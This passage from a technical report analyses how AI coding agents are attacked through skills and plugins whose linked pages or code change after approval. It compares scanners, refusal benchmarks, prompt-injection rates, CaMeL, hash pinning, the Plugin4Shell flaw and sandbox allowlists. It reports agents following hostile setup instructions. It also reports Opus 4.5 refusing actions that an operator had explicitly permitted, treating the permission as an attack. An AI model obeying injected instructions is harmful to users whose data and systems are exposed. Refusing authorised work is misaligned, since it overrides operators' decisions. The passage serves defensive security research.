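A scanner that warned about every link would flag AIR's skill, but it would also flag about half of all other skills, judging by PromptArmor's 52% figure. Xiong and Zhang found signs of network access in 57% of the ClawHub skills they could read, though the text patterns they used also match ordinary web addresses.

A warning on half of all skills says very little about any one of them. Suppose 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and suppose every malicious skill contains a link. If 52% of all skills contain one, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

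0.16% / 52% ≈ 0.3%

The warning roughly doubles the probability that a skill is malicious, but about 997 of every 1,000 flagged skills would still be harmless. Koc and colleagues cite research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings, and users who see warnings on half of all skills would probably do the same.

When malicious skills are rare, even a scanner with low error rates can flag more harmless skills than malicious ones. Among 100,000 skills with the same 0.16% share, a scanner with SkillDetonate's rates would catch about 140 of the 160 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. A marketplace could have people review 2,000 skills, but it would struggle to review 52,000.

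A warning that a skill links to a page that can change may be accurate but still useless. If the page is Google's own documentation, for example, most users will reasonably accept the risk. Koc and colleagues found that 33% of the skills ClawHub judged clean still carried a SkillSpector advisory. One was an openly described tool that needs sensitive access to copy the user's meeting notes to local files.

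Checking a skill against the project it belongs to can remove many alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model compare each skill with the repository around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious, and each comparison cost less than a cent. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all harmless. But the model read at most 100 lines from each of three files, so it could have missed something. The method would also have favoured AIR's skill, because it sat in a genuine and popular repository.

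A scanner could warn more selectively by using the four conditions for a harmful delayed channel. It can skip links to text that can't change and links the agent has no reason to open, and it can prioritize packages whose agent can run commands. This should produce far fewer warnings than flagging every web address.

The scanner still has to assess whether the user should trust the page's owner, and it can be wrong, as Gen Agent Trust Hub was about AIR's domain. If a warning had named the address and stated that the agent would install software by following whatever instructions it found there, the user would at least have had a reason to check who owned the address.

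## Can the agent refuse instructions that arrive later?

An agent can refuse a hostile instruction that no scanner caught, and models released in 2026 refuse much more often than earlier models. But none of the tests below measure how often an agent refuses when an approved skill has told it to follow a page and the page later turns hostile. Some agent designs prevent fetched text from adding steps to the agent's work, so they don't rely on the model to refuse, but this also stops some useful skills from working.

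### How models rank instructions

The instruction hierarchy ranks text by its source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools, which includes web pages and files. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this ranking after comparing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The first attempt to train a model this way used GPT-3.5, three levels and artificial examples of conflicting instructions, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The 2026 paper trains a model on five levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others. Both models learn the ranking from examples, so they can still get unfamiliar cases wrong.

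### How a page borrows the user's authority

Suppose the developer's form-filling skill includes an instruction to read a documentation page and follow any setup steps there. Later, someone adds a step to the page that installs a helper program. The page is tool output, so by rank the model shouldn't follow instructions in it. But the user approved the skill, which includes the instruction to follow the page, so the new step carries the authority the user gave the skill.

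The hierarchy doesn't determine whether the agent should refuse here, because no two instructions openly conflict. The user wants a completed form, the skill describes how to produce one, and the page presents the helper program as part of the process. Refusing would be a mistake if the form's publisher really has changed its software, but the model has to judge whether it has mostly from the text of the page, which an attacker may have written.

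Adding more levels of authority doesn't help much. If a page named by a skill has the same rank as the skill, the page's owner gains the skill's authority. If the page ranks no higher than any other page, the agent can't follow live documentation.

Even when a skill has no linked page, a defence can't simply ignore the skill's instructions. It has to work out which ones are bad, as *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out.

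### Tests with hostile skills

Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark of 202 pairs, each combining a hostile instruction in a skill with an ordinary user task. In 76 pairs, the instruction was something no agent should ever do, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, the instruction, such as copying documents to an outside backup server, could be legitimate in some workplaces. The team tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in each company's own coding agent.

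The obviously harmful instructions succeeded in 8.5% of single runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate reported, and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the highest. The results for the ambiguous instructions are less certain because the paper's main text gives a range of 41% to 79%, while its appendix gives 8.6% to 67.6% for what appears to be the same condition. In both versions, Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Flash the highest. Haiku's low rate may not be entirely due to caution, since the appendix shows that it also completed the fewest user tasks, about 65%.

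The researchers also tried forbidding the ambiguous actions in the highest-ranking standing instructions each agent allowed. According to the appendix, this cut the attack success rate from 60% to 26% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 27% to 7% for Opus 4.5, but only from 68% to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. An explicit, higher-ranking rule therefore helped, but the agents often followed the skill anyway.

When the rule instead permitted the action, Opus 4.5 carried it out only 1.4% of the time. Some of its responses described the permission as part of an attack. Rejecting such permissions protects users from hostile skills, but it also blocks work that an organisation has authorised.

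Models were worse at catching attacks in scripts, often because they ran a script without reading it. The obviously harmful attacks succeeded 63% of the time when hidden in a script and 54% when written in the skill's text. AIR's test also involved a script, since the replaced page contained instructions for agents to download and run one.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in August, reported in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 attack commands from a library that security teams use for testing and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command. Each of the resulting 2,826 skill files presented its command as a required setup step. The team then asked two agents, Gemini CLI (using Gemini 3 Flash) and Qwen Code (using Qwen3-Coder-Plus), to build a simple web app in a folder containing one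 of the files. Both agents had automatic approval for every action.

The study counted an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the command, even if the command never ran. The attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. Each range comes from two ways of scoring the same runs. The team confirmed that a command ran in only one of 5,629 runs, and plausibly attributes this to a two-minute time limit and a restrictive sandbox.

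The request may also have raised the rates, because it told the agents to review the available skills and "execute necessary steps non-interactively", which comes close to asking them to carry out the setup step. The Qwen figure is less reliable than the Gemini one because the three language models that scored the runs gave estimates for it ranging from 22% to 95%. A blind check by one of the researchers supported a figure of about 71%.

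The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of runs. In 74 other runs, Qwen Code skipped the command because it seemed unrelated to building a web app. Skipping unrelated commands would have helped little against AIR's page, because its added step looked like part of setting up software the task needed.

In both studies, the hostile instruction was in the skill from the start, so neither tested instructions fetched after installation. *SkillHarm* (2026) comes closer to testing this. In one of its attacks, a skill package changes during a first task, and the benchmark checks for harm after a second. The benchmark covers eight combinations of model and agent, including Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and counts an attack as successful only if the harm occurs.

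The blog post *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports SkillHarm success rates of 69.3% for skills that change themselves and 86.3% for skills with a fixed attack, but doesn't say whether these are averages. The 69.3% rate suggests that agents often keep following a skill after its text changes. It doesn't show how they would respond to a changed web page, because the change in this test comes from the package.

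### What developers' system cards report

Developers publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In these tests, the agent encounters hostile text while working, as it would with instructions fetched after installation. But OpenAI defines prompt injection as an attempt to redirect the agent beyond the user's request. That definition fits text on a stranger's web page better than text on a page that an approved skill told the agent to follow.

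OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,810 attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The test used GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI had trained Astra against, so Astra may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. Astra also scored 99.99% on a test of the instruction hierarchy, but that test covers users who try to override the developer, not borrowed authority.

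Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two companies give different figures for Sol, 20.0% and 27.0%, so they must have used different attacks or set up the model differently. Readers therefore can't conclude from these results that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

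Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a 129-scenario test of browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but a true attack success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in 129 trials.

The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the older Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

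An attacker who controls a live page can easily make repeated attempts to compromise an agent that reads it. If the agent checks the page every four hours, as Moltbook's skill instructs, the attacker gets 15 attempts in two and a half days. The attacker can also reach many agents at once. If 0.2% of first attempts succeeded, a page read by 10,000 agents would compromise about 20 of them. The rate could be much higher when an installed package tells the agent to follow the page, because the agent then has more reason to obey it.

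### Designs that don't rely on refusal

An agent can be safer than the model inside it if other software limits the damage the model's mistakes can do. In CaMeL, a 2025 design described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted content but can't use tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call.

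*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which give the agent a different task, from attacks on data flow, which keep the task the same but give the agent false answers. Fixing the plan in advance stops control-flow attacks. Tracking the origin of data limits data-flow attacks, because the interpreter can refuse to use a web page's data in a sensitive action.

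*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, while performing about as well on ordinary tasks. Microsoft's FIDES also uses fixed rules to control the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But AgentDojo dates from 2024, before Anthropic introduced skills, so CaMeL's score doesn't show how well it would work with skills.

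Schmotz and colleagues doubt that such designs suit skills, because a fixed plan has to come from a trusted source, usually the user's request, and a skill adds instructions that the user never wrote. A possible workaround would be to let the planner also read the installed skill, but treat everything fetched later as data. This would prevent a page that changed after installation from adding harmful steps to the plan, as long as the skill's own files stayed the same, though a skill that was already malicious when installed could still add them.

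### A page that can supply a value but not a step

With this arrangement, the form-filling skill might produce the following plan:

1. Open the documentation page.
2. Find the form's current version number.
3. Run the skill's script with that number and the user's details.
4. Save the completed form.

At installation, the page gives the version as 7. A month later, it gives the version as 8 and includes an instruction to install a helper program first. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this text also decides what to do next, so it may install the program. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the page and returns a version number. Even if the new instruction fools it, the quarantined model has no tools to install anything, and the interpreter carries out only the four steps in the plan.

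Even if the interpreter accepts only whole numbers, the page's owner can still supply the wrong number and make the agent fill in an outdated form.

A false value can do more damage if the plan also emails the completed form to an address given on the page. The owner could substitute their own address and receive the user's details without changing any step of the plan. Because the interpreter tracks where data came from, a policy can forbid sending personal details to an address taken from the page. A sandbox that permits email without this check would let the message through, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

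People have to write those policies and can get them wrong. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python for its plans, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

### What usefulness is lost

A fixed plan takes away much of an agent's ability to adapt. If the form's script fails because a library is missing, an ordinary agent can read the error message and install the library. CaMeL's planner never receives tool output, so it can't change the plan in response. The task stops unless the original plan allowed for that error or a person intervenes.

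How much this matters depends on the skill. The form-filling skill needs only a number from its page, so it would lose little. Vercel's design-review skill could probably keep its live rules too, since a quarantined model could check the user's code against them and return a list of problems. Someone who tampered with the rules could still make the review miss a fault, but couldn't make the agent run a command.

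A skill that gets its installation steps from outside documentation, as AIR's did, would stop working. Its author would have to put the steps in the package and publish a new version whenever they changed. Moltbook's heartbeat would lose most of its purpose, because the page exists to give agents new things to do. The planner could allow a fixed set of actions, such as reading the feed and upvoting posts, but any new activity would require an update to the skill.

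## What can pinning fix, and where does it fail?

Pinning means a client accepts only the exact content someone has reviewed. If agents had pinned the documentation page in AIR's landing-page test, the attack would have failed when AIR changed the page. But current products mostly pin a package's own files, not the pages it fetches. Even those pins can fail. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026), four major coding agents didn't check that the code they installed matched the pin.

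### Hashes and lockfiles

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of text or code into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes those characters to ef537f25.

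SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second text with the same hash as a given one. If a fetched page has the same hash as the approved page, the client can safely assume the two are identical.

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash of the package's code. A publisher could reuse a version number, such as 1.0.15, for different code, but the new code would have a different hash.

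In the earlier model, *c*(*t*) is the content that a package fetches at time *t*. If *H* is the hash function, a client that pins the content gives it to the model only when

*H*(*c*(*t*)) = *H*(*c*(0))

If the package also stays the same, the agent then works from exactly what the reviewer approved. The reviewer may still have made a mistake, but nobody can change the text afterwards without the client detecting it.

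### A setup page that changes by one sentence

Suppose the form-filling skill reads a setup page with three sentences. They tell the agent to use version 7 of the form, fill in the fields from top to bottom, and save the result as a PDF. A reviewer approves the page, keeps a copy, and records its address and SHA-256 hash in a lockfile. Each time the skill runs, the client does the following:

1. It downloads the page without showing it to the model.
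2. It computes the hash of the download.
3. It compares this hash with the one in the lockfile.
4. It gives the text to the model only if the two match.

A month later, the page's owner rewrites the last sentence so that the agent also emails the PDF to an outside address. The hashes no longer match, so the model never receives the new sentence. The client can stop the task, continue with the saved copy, or ask someone to review the change. For a useful review, the client should show the old and new text side by side, which requires the saved copy because the hash can't show which sentence changed.

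The comparison would also fail if the owner had only changed "version 7" to "version 8". A hash shows that something changed, and a person or another tool has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

Pinning also protects against a server that sends reviewers a harmless page and users a hostile one, because the user's copy has to match the reviewer's. This works only if the client gives the model the same copy that it checked. If the agent downloads the page again after the check, the server can send something else. The agent could also bypass the check by fetching the page with a shell command, so the harness has to control that route too.

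Ordinary web pages are hard to pin because many contain a date, an advert or a code that changes with each visit, which causes a mismatch even when the instructions are the same. An author can avoid this by putting the instructions in a plain text file.

### Each part needs its own pin

A pin on one part of a package doesn't cover the others.

| What to pin | What to record | What can still change |
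|---|---|---|
| The package | A hash of every file, or the exact revision in its code repository | Anything the package fetches |
| Its dependencies | The exact version and hash of each library or plugin, including those that they depend on in turn | Services that the libraries contact |
| Tool definitions | A hash of each tool's name, description, parameters and annotations | The server's code and its results |
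| Each remote text that the agent treats as instructions | The address and a hash of the text | Other pages that the text tells the agent to read |

AIR's test shows why the last row matters. AIR never edited its skill after publication, so a client that pinned every file in the package would have found no changes. The agent would still have opened the documentation link and followed AIR's new instructions. The same would happen with Moltbook's heartbeat if a user pinned the skill but still let the agent fetch the heartbeat page.

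Dependencies are easy to pin too loosely. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a plugin can depend on another plugin and specify its version, and a plugin can also come from npm with either an exact version or a range. The range ^2.0.0 accepts any later 2.x release, so the publisher can still send new code.

A client that pins tool definitions has to allow for servers that might list the same tools in a different order or show different tools to different accounts. It could sort the tools by name, hash each one separately and keep a record for each account, then block only the tool whose definition changed. This would catch the rewritten descriptions in a rug pull, but not changes to the text the tools return. Red Hat points out that the operator can change that text without changing the plugin's repository, so no reviewer sees it.

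### Bundling, hashing or signing

A package author can close a delayed control channel by putting the text in the package instead of having the agent fetch it. The package's pin then covers the text, and the agent can read it offline. But every correction needs a new release, which users have to install.

With hashing, the text stays on the web, but the client accepts only the reviewed version. This makes sense when several packages use the same document or when the document is too large to bundle. If the page's owner edits or deletes it, the skill stops working unless the client kept a copy. Requiring a new review for every change also removes much of the advantage of keeping the text on the web, so bundling is usually simpler for a short page of instructions.

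Signed updates let the text change without a new review each time. The publisher signs each version with a private key, and the client checks the signature with a public key it received earlier. Microsoft describes a plugin installer that checks every plugin's signature against a set of trusted keys before writing anything to disk. A client could check a page of instructions the same way.

A signature would protect users if a stranger took over an expired domain, because the stranger wouldn't have the publisher's key. It would have helped with the dead links that AIR claimed in its SkillJacking research. It wouldn't have helped in the landing-page test, because AIR was the publisher and could have signed the hostile page itself. A signature proves that the key holder approved the text, but the key holder may be dishonest. The key can also pass to a new owner when a company is sold, as Moltbook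 was, and the signatures will remain valid.

A thief who copies the private key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates tied to the publisher's identity. It also records each signature in a public log, where publishers can notice signatures they didn't make. Clients still need to reject old versions, because an attacker could otherwise send an outdated page that contains a known mistake but still has a valid signature.

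### What current products record and check

In Claude Code, the person who runs a marketplace decides whether to pin a plugin. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, the catalogue entry for a plugin in a git repository can include a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact revision. Without a hash, Claude Code uses the branch or tag named in the entry, or the repository's default branch if the entry names neither.

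Claude Code can also install a plugin from a zip file. The catalogue can give the file's SHA-256 hash, though this is optional too. If it does, Claude Code checks each download against the hash and refuses to install a file that doesn't match.

Users can pin the catalogue itself to a branch or tag, but not to a commit, so whoever controls the catalogue can replace an approved commit hash with a new one. Plugins stored in the same repository as the catalogue have no separate commit pin, so they can change along with it.

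Anthropic's documentation also uses "pinned" in a weaker sense. A plugin with a version number is "pinned" to that number, so users receive an update only when the number changes. The publisher chooses the number, so this kind of pinning controls when updates arrive but doesn't protect users from the publisher.

Claude Code also accepts plugins that a program on the user's computer generates. It reruns the program once per session and, by default, installs the resulting files as a new version if their hash has changed. The user has to approve changes to the command that starts the program, but not changes to the files it produces. A security pin would instead prevent these automatic updates.

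Sources disagree about whether Codex pins plugins. The blog post *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports that Codex 0.147.0 has no signatures or content-hash pins for skill files and doesn't check the files again between sessions, but AIR lists Codex among the agents that install plugins at a pinned commit. The blog post probably goes too far in ruling out pins, since a commit hash depends on the contents of the files. Both accounts would fit a product that pins a plugin when downloading it but doesn't check the files afterwards. A skill that rewrites its own files, like those in the SkillHarm test, could exploit the lack of later checks.

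The installer for skills.sh creates two lockfiles, according to the Skills CLI documentation. One covers all the skills a user has installed and records a hash of each skill's folder on GitHub. The installer uses these hashes to check for updates. The other covers a single project and is meant to be shared with the team. It records a SHA-256 hash of the names and contents of each skill's files, so renaming or editing a file changes the hash. The hash excludes the folder where JavaScript libraries are normally installed, so changes to those libraries can go undetected.

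The Skills CLI documentation doesn't mention checking these hashes when an agent loads a skill. Unless the agent or another program checks them, the lockfile can help a team find a change later but won't stop the changed skill from running.

Agent Plugins 1.0 is a shared format for plugins that work with several agents. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published it in August 2026. Its specification has no field for a hash or signature and doesn't define a lockfile. A plugin's version number, which agents can use to look for updates, is optional. A remote MCP server is listed only as an address with optional connection headers, so the package doesn't pin the server's tool definitions.

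This is partly deliberate. Vercel says the format leaves installation, distribution and policy to each client, and the Agentic AI Foundation says clients keep control of installation and permissions. A hash inside the package also wouldn't be much use, because someone who replaced the package could replace the hash. It has to be stored somewhere the package's publisher can't edit, such as a marketplace's catalogue or the user's project.

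The format still makes a complete pin harder. It gives each plugin a writable data folder that survives updates, and suggests storing installed libraries and generated code there, where a hash of the plugin's own folder would miss them. However, the specification forbids one kind of runtime fetch. Each plugin links to the schema that defines its format, but clients must use a copy they already have and never download the schema while loading a plugin.

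### Do plugin updates have pins?

Red Hat's August 2026 guide to Claude Code plugins says that updates have no version pin or content hash, and that reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the default branch. A month later, AIR described commit pinning as the industry's answer to rug pulls. Anthropic's documentation explains most of the disagreement. A plugin entry without a branch, tag or commit hash works as Red Hat describes, while an entry with a commit hash is pinned to that commit, at least by design.

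The marketplace system does offer such pins, contrary to Red Hat's claim, but Red Hat is right that users can't count on them. Users also can't add a pin to someone else's catalogue, though they can check the catalogue entry for a commit hash before installing the plugin.

Red Hat recommends installing from a tag (a named release) instead of the default branch. A tag is better than following every new edit, but a maintainer can normally move it to different code, so Red Hat advises maintainers to enable protection against this. A commit hash is stronger because it doesn't depend on the maintainer's settings.

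### Plugin4Shell

AIR found in May 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit without confirming that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while the agent reported that it had installed the approved version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell, told the vendors in June, and published it on 17 September.

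After downloading the code, the agent should compare the pin with the commit actually in the plugin's folder and stop if they differ. This check is missing, and *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code. Claude Code's zip files, which were added later, already get a comparable check.

| Agent | Response as of 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
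| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

OpenAI had released a later version of Codex by early August, so people who kept it up to date had the fix more than a month before AIR published the flaw. Copilot users had no complete fix. AIR says a marketplace can block the version of the attack that affects Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this doesn't protect Gemini CLI.

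Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system the attack relies on. That removes this bug, but an agent without pins needs some other way to keep an approved plugin from changing.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an automatic update can install the wrong code without any action from the user. This can happen to an already installed plugin only after the marketplace changes the pin, usually because the publisher has released a new version. AIR also says that automatic updates are the default in Claude Code, but *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* notes that this default applies to official marketplaces, not third-party ones.

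AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it has a reason to make the flaw sound serious. Its claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is doubtful, because Check Point had reported more than a year earlier that Cursor let someone replace an approved server command in a shared repository. AIR's estimate of millions of affected agents seems to be based on how many people use these products, but only people with a plugin from a hostile or hijacked repository were in direct danger. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

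The repair makes a commit pin work as users already thought it did, but the pin still doesn't cover web pages. A correctly patched agent could install AIR's landing-page skill at the approved commit and still follow the changed documentation.

### Seal and similar proposals

Several proposals would check a package each time an agent loads it. samy-blog.pages.dev's *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* describes Seal, a specification for a lockfile that any coding agent could use. After a person reviews a plugin, Seal records a SHA-256 hash of every file. The agent hashes the files again before loading the plugin and warns the user or blocks the plugin if anyone has changed, added or removed a file.

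Seal's check would catch a malicious update and, if it runs before every session, a skill that rewrote itself during the previous one. The developer says Seal checks only whether a plugin has changed since it was approved, so it won't flag a malicious plugin that the reviewer approved. It also doesn't monitor what the plugin does while running.

*gskill* (2026) describes a working package manager that can install and verify identical copies of skills for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Tank's lockfile also records each skill's permissions, which could help a reviewer notice, for example, that an update adds network access to a form-filling skill's permissions, even if the changed files are long.

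All three tools protect installed files. To close a delayed control channel, they would also need to record the pages that a skill tells the agent to follow, and the agent would have to check each page before the model read it. The check itself is not technically difficult, as OpenClaw already has an option that makes a command fail if a downloaded marketplace feed doesn't match an expected SHA-256 hash. Checking a skill's instructions this way is harder, mainly because the agent may find its own pages as it works, so nobody has a full list to pin.

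### Would Chrome's rule work for agents?

Chrome had a similar problem with browser extensions. A developer could submit a harmless extension for review and later have it load different code from a server. Manifest V3, Chrome's current extension format, requires developers to include the extension's code in the package they submit, with narrow exceptions such as tools for running scripts that users supply.

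Extensions can still fetch data, such as images or a configuration file that turns on a feature already in the package. The Chrome Web Store's policy requires the logic that uses this data to be in the package, so reviewers can see what the extension does.

The distinction between code and data is less useful for an agent than for a browser, because an agent may run a command after reading text that a browser would normally just display. If the harness had enforced a rule that banned remote scripts but allowed remote text, AIR's agents could not have run the final script. AIR could still have used remote text to ask the agents to do harm with tools they already had.

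Google's policy also forbids an extension from including an interpreter that runs complex commands from a server, even if the extension downloads those commands as data. An agent that follows a live page works much like such an interpreter. By this standard, a setup page counts as code if an agent follows its instructions, even if the page contains only English.

A similar rule for agent packages could require authors to include all instructions in the package and use remote content only to fill in specific values, such as the form's version number. Moltbook's heartbeat would break the rule, while Vercel's live design rules would be a borderline case.

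A marketplace could reject packages that openly tell the agent to follow instructions on a live page, but it couldn't guarantee that a model would treat every other page as data. Chrome can block a remote script with ordinary software, but an agent can't reliably enforce the equivalent rule without something like CaMeL, which separates the plan from the fetched content.

### What pinning costs

Pinned documentation goes out of date. If Google changes the Stitch SDK, a skill pinned to last year's instructions may install the wrong version or call a function that no longer exists. Someone then has to notice the change and approve a new copy before the skill works properly again.

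Pins can also keep security fixes from users, because a library with a known flaw stays in place until someone updates the lockfile. Red Hat recommends pairing pinned dependencies with Dependabot, a GitHub tool that looks for newer versions and proposes updates. The maintainer can then review each one instead of accepting every release automatically. Even after a fix is published, users of a Claude Code zip plugin keep the old copy if the publisher replaces the file and its hash but forgets to raise a declared version number.

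Reviewing changes takes time, and people do it less carefully when there are too many. Suppose a team pins 40 packages and pages, and each changes once a month. That makes 480 reviews a year, or about two every working day. Most will be harmless edits, so staff may start approving them out of habit, and a hostile sentence could get through with a freshly recorded hash. Showing reviewers only the changed lines would help, as would using fewer live pages.

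A team could also wait a few days before accepting a new version, in case someone else finds a problem first. This means fewer urgent reviews, but it delays security fixes by the same few days and gives little protection against an attacker who sends the hostile version to only one company.

Some content, such as emails and search results, has to be live, so nobody can approve it in advance. The defender then has to limit what the agent can do after reading it or restrict which sources the agent can reach.

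Users also can't pin a remote service completely. The client can refuse any change to the document-storage server's tool definitions, but the operator can still change the code behind them.

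## Can an allowlist keep the agent away from hostile content?

An allowlist can keep an agent away from unlisted pages, but it can't protect the agent if a listed page turns hostile. A list that excluded AIR's documentation domain would have stopped the landing-page test. It wouldn't help if someone broke into Google's real Stitch site, because the agent is supposed to read that site. Giving the agent a reviewed internal copy of the page protects against such a break-in, and limiting the agent's access reduces the harm when a hostile instruction still gets through.

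### Three different lists

"Allowlist" can mean a list of packages people may install, sources the agent may read, or destinations it may send data to.

| What the list covers | What it would have blocked in AIR's test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Packages to install | The skill, unless someone had approved it | Changes to a page that an approved package fetches |
| Sources to read | AIR's replaced page | Hostile text on a listed source |
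| Destinations for data | The message with the user's email address | Damage on the user's own computer, such as deleted files |

Claude Code has an installation list for channel plugins, which can push messages to the agent. An administrator can name each permitted plugin and its marketplace, and an empty list blocks all channel plugins. Installation lists also need to cover tool servers. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* describes how a Copilot user can add a remote server by typing its address into a dialog, so a company would have to apply its list at that step.

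An installation allowlist would have helped against the skills.sh copies with misleading names, if its author had chosen the originals. It would have helped less against AIR, whose skill looked harmless to anyone deciding whether to approve it.

Reading and sending are hard to separate because an ordinary web request does both. The agent sends an address, which can contain data, and receives a page. Most network controls therefore use one list of hosts for both directions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a partial separation: the cloud version of Codex can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods normally used for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the server still receives the full address of every page the agent requests.

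### Settings, sandboxes and proxies

A rule in the prompt, such as "read only Google's documentation", can't enforce an allowlist, because the model can disregard it and text on a hostile page can lead the model to do so. In tests by Schmotz and colleagues, agents often carried out actions that their highest-ranking instructions had forbidden. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, affect what Claude tries to do, but the Claude Code program controls what it is allowed to do.

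The program can check the agent's settings before each tool call. This works well for a built-in web tool, because the program can see the requested address. It works badly for shell commands, which can express the same request in many ways. Anthropic warns that rules meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile, and that limiting the web tool achieves little if the agent can still reach any site through the shell.

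An operating-system sandbox closes this gap by blocking the command's direct access to the network. The command can connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to permitted hosts. The restriction applies however the model words the command and also covers any programs the command starts.

The proxy in Claude Code normally has access to the host name but not the path or contents, which are encrypted. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination, and recommends that anyone who needs a stronger guarantee use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

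OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to configure network access according to where each tool connection runs. An allowlist on the developer's computer can block the connection to the document-storage server, but once it permits the connection, it can't control what the server reads or where the server's operator sends the documents.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex on a user's computer, June 2026 |
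|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | No hosts approved at first, and a prompt for each new one | Off, and a prompt when a command needs the network |
| Web access outside the shell | A fetch tool with its own permission rules | A search tool that uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in fetch tool, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. The sandbox's allowlist would not have stopped Claude from reading AIR's page with the fetch tool, though it could have stopped the script from sending the user's email address. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox program, so that one boundary covers all these parts.

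Other settings affect how strictly the sandbox is enforced. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox, unless the user has turned this off. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox by default, but a user can make it exit instead. With the `strictAllowlist` setting, Claude Code blocks unlisted hosts without asking, and an administrator can prevent developers from adding hosts.

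Codex starts with tighter defaults, but turning on network access can remove more protection than a user expects. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands then have unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the network proxy. If the proxy is on but no hosts are listed, commands can't reach any outside site.

The cloud version of Codex can use the network to install software during setup, then works offline by default. This would keep the agent from fetching a hostile page halfway through a task, but setup could still install a malicious library.

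Codex's search tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to newly planted instructions. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. A stored copy may delay a hostile edit from reaching the agent, but it doesn't pin the content, because OpenAI can update the copy without the user's review.

### One skill that needs two hosts

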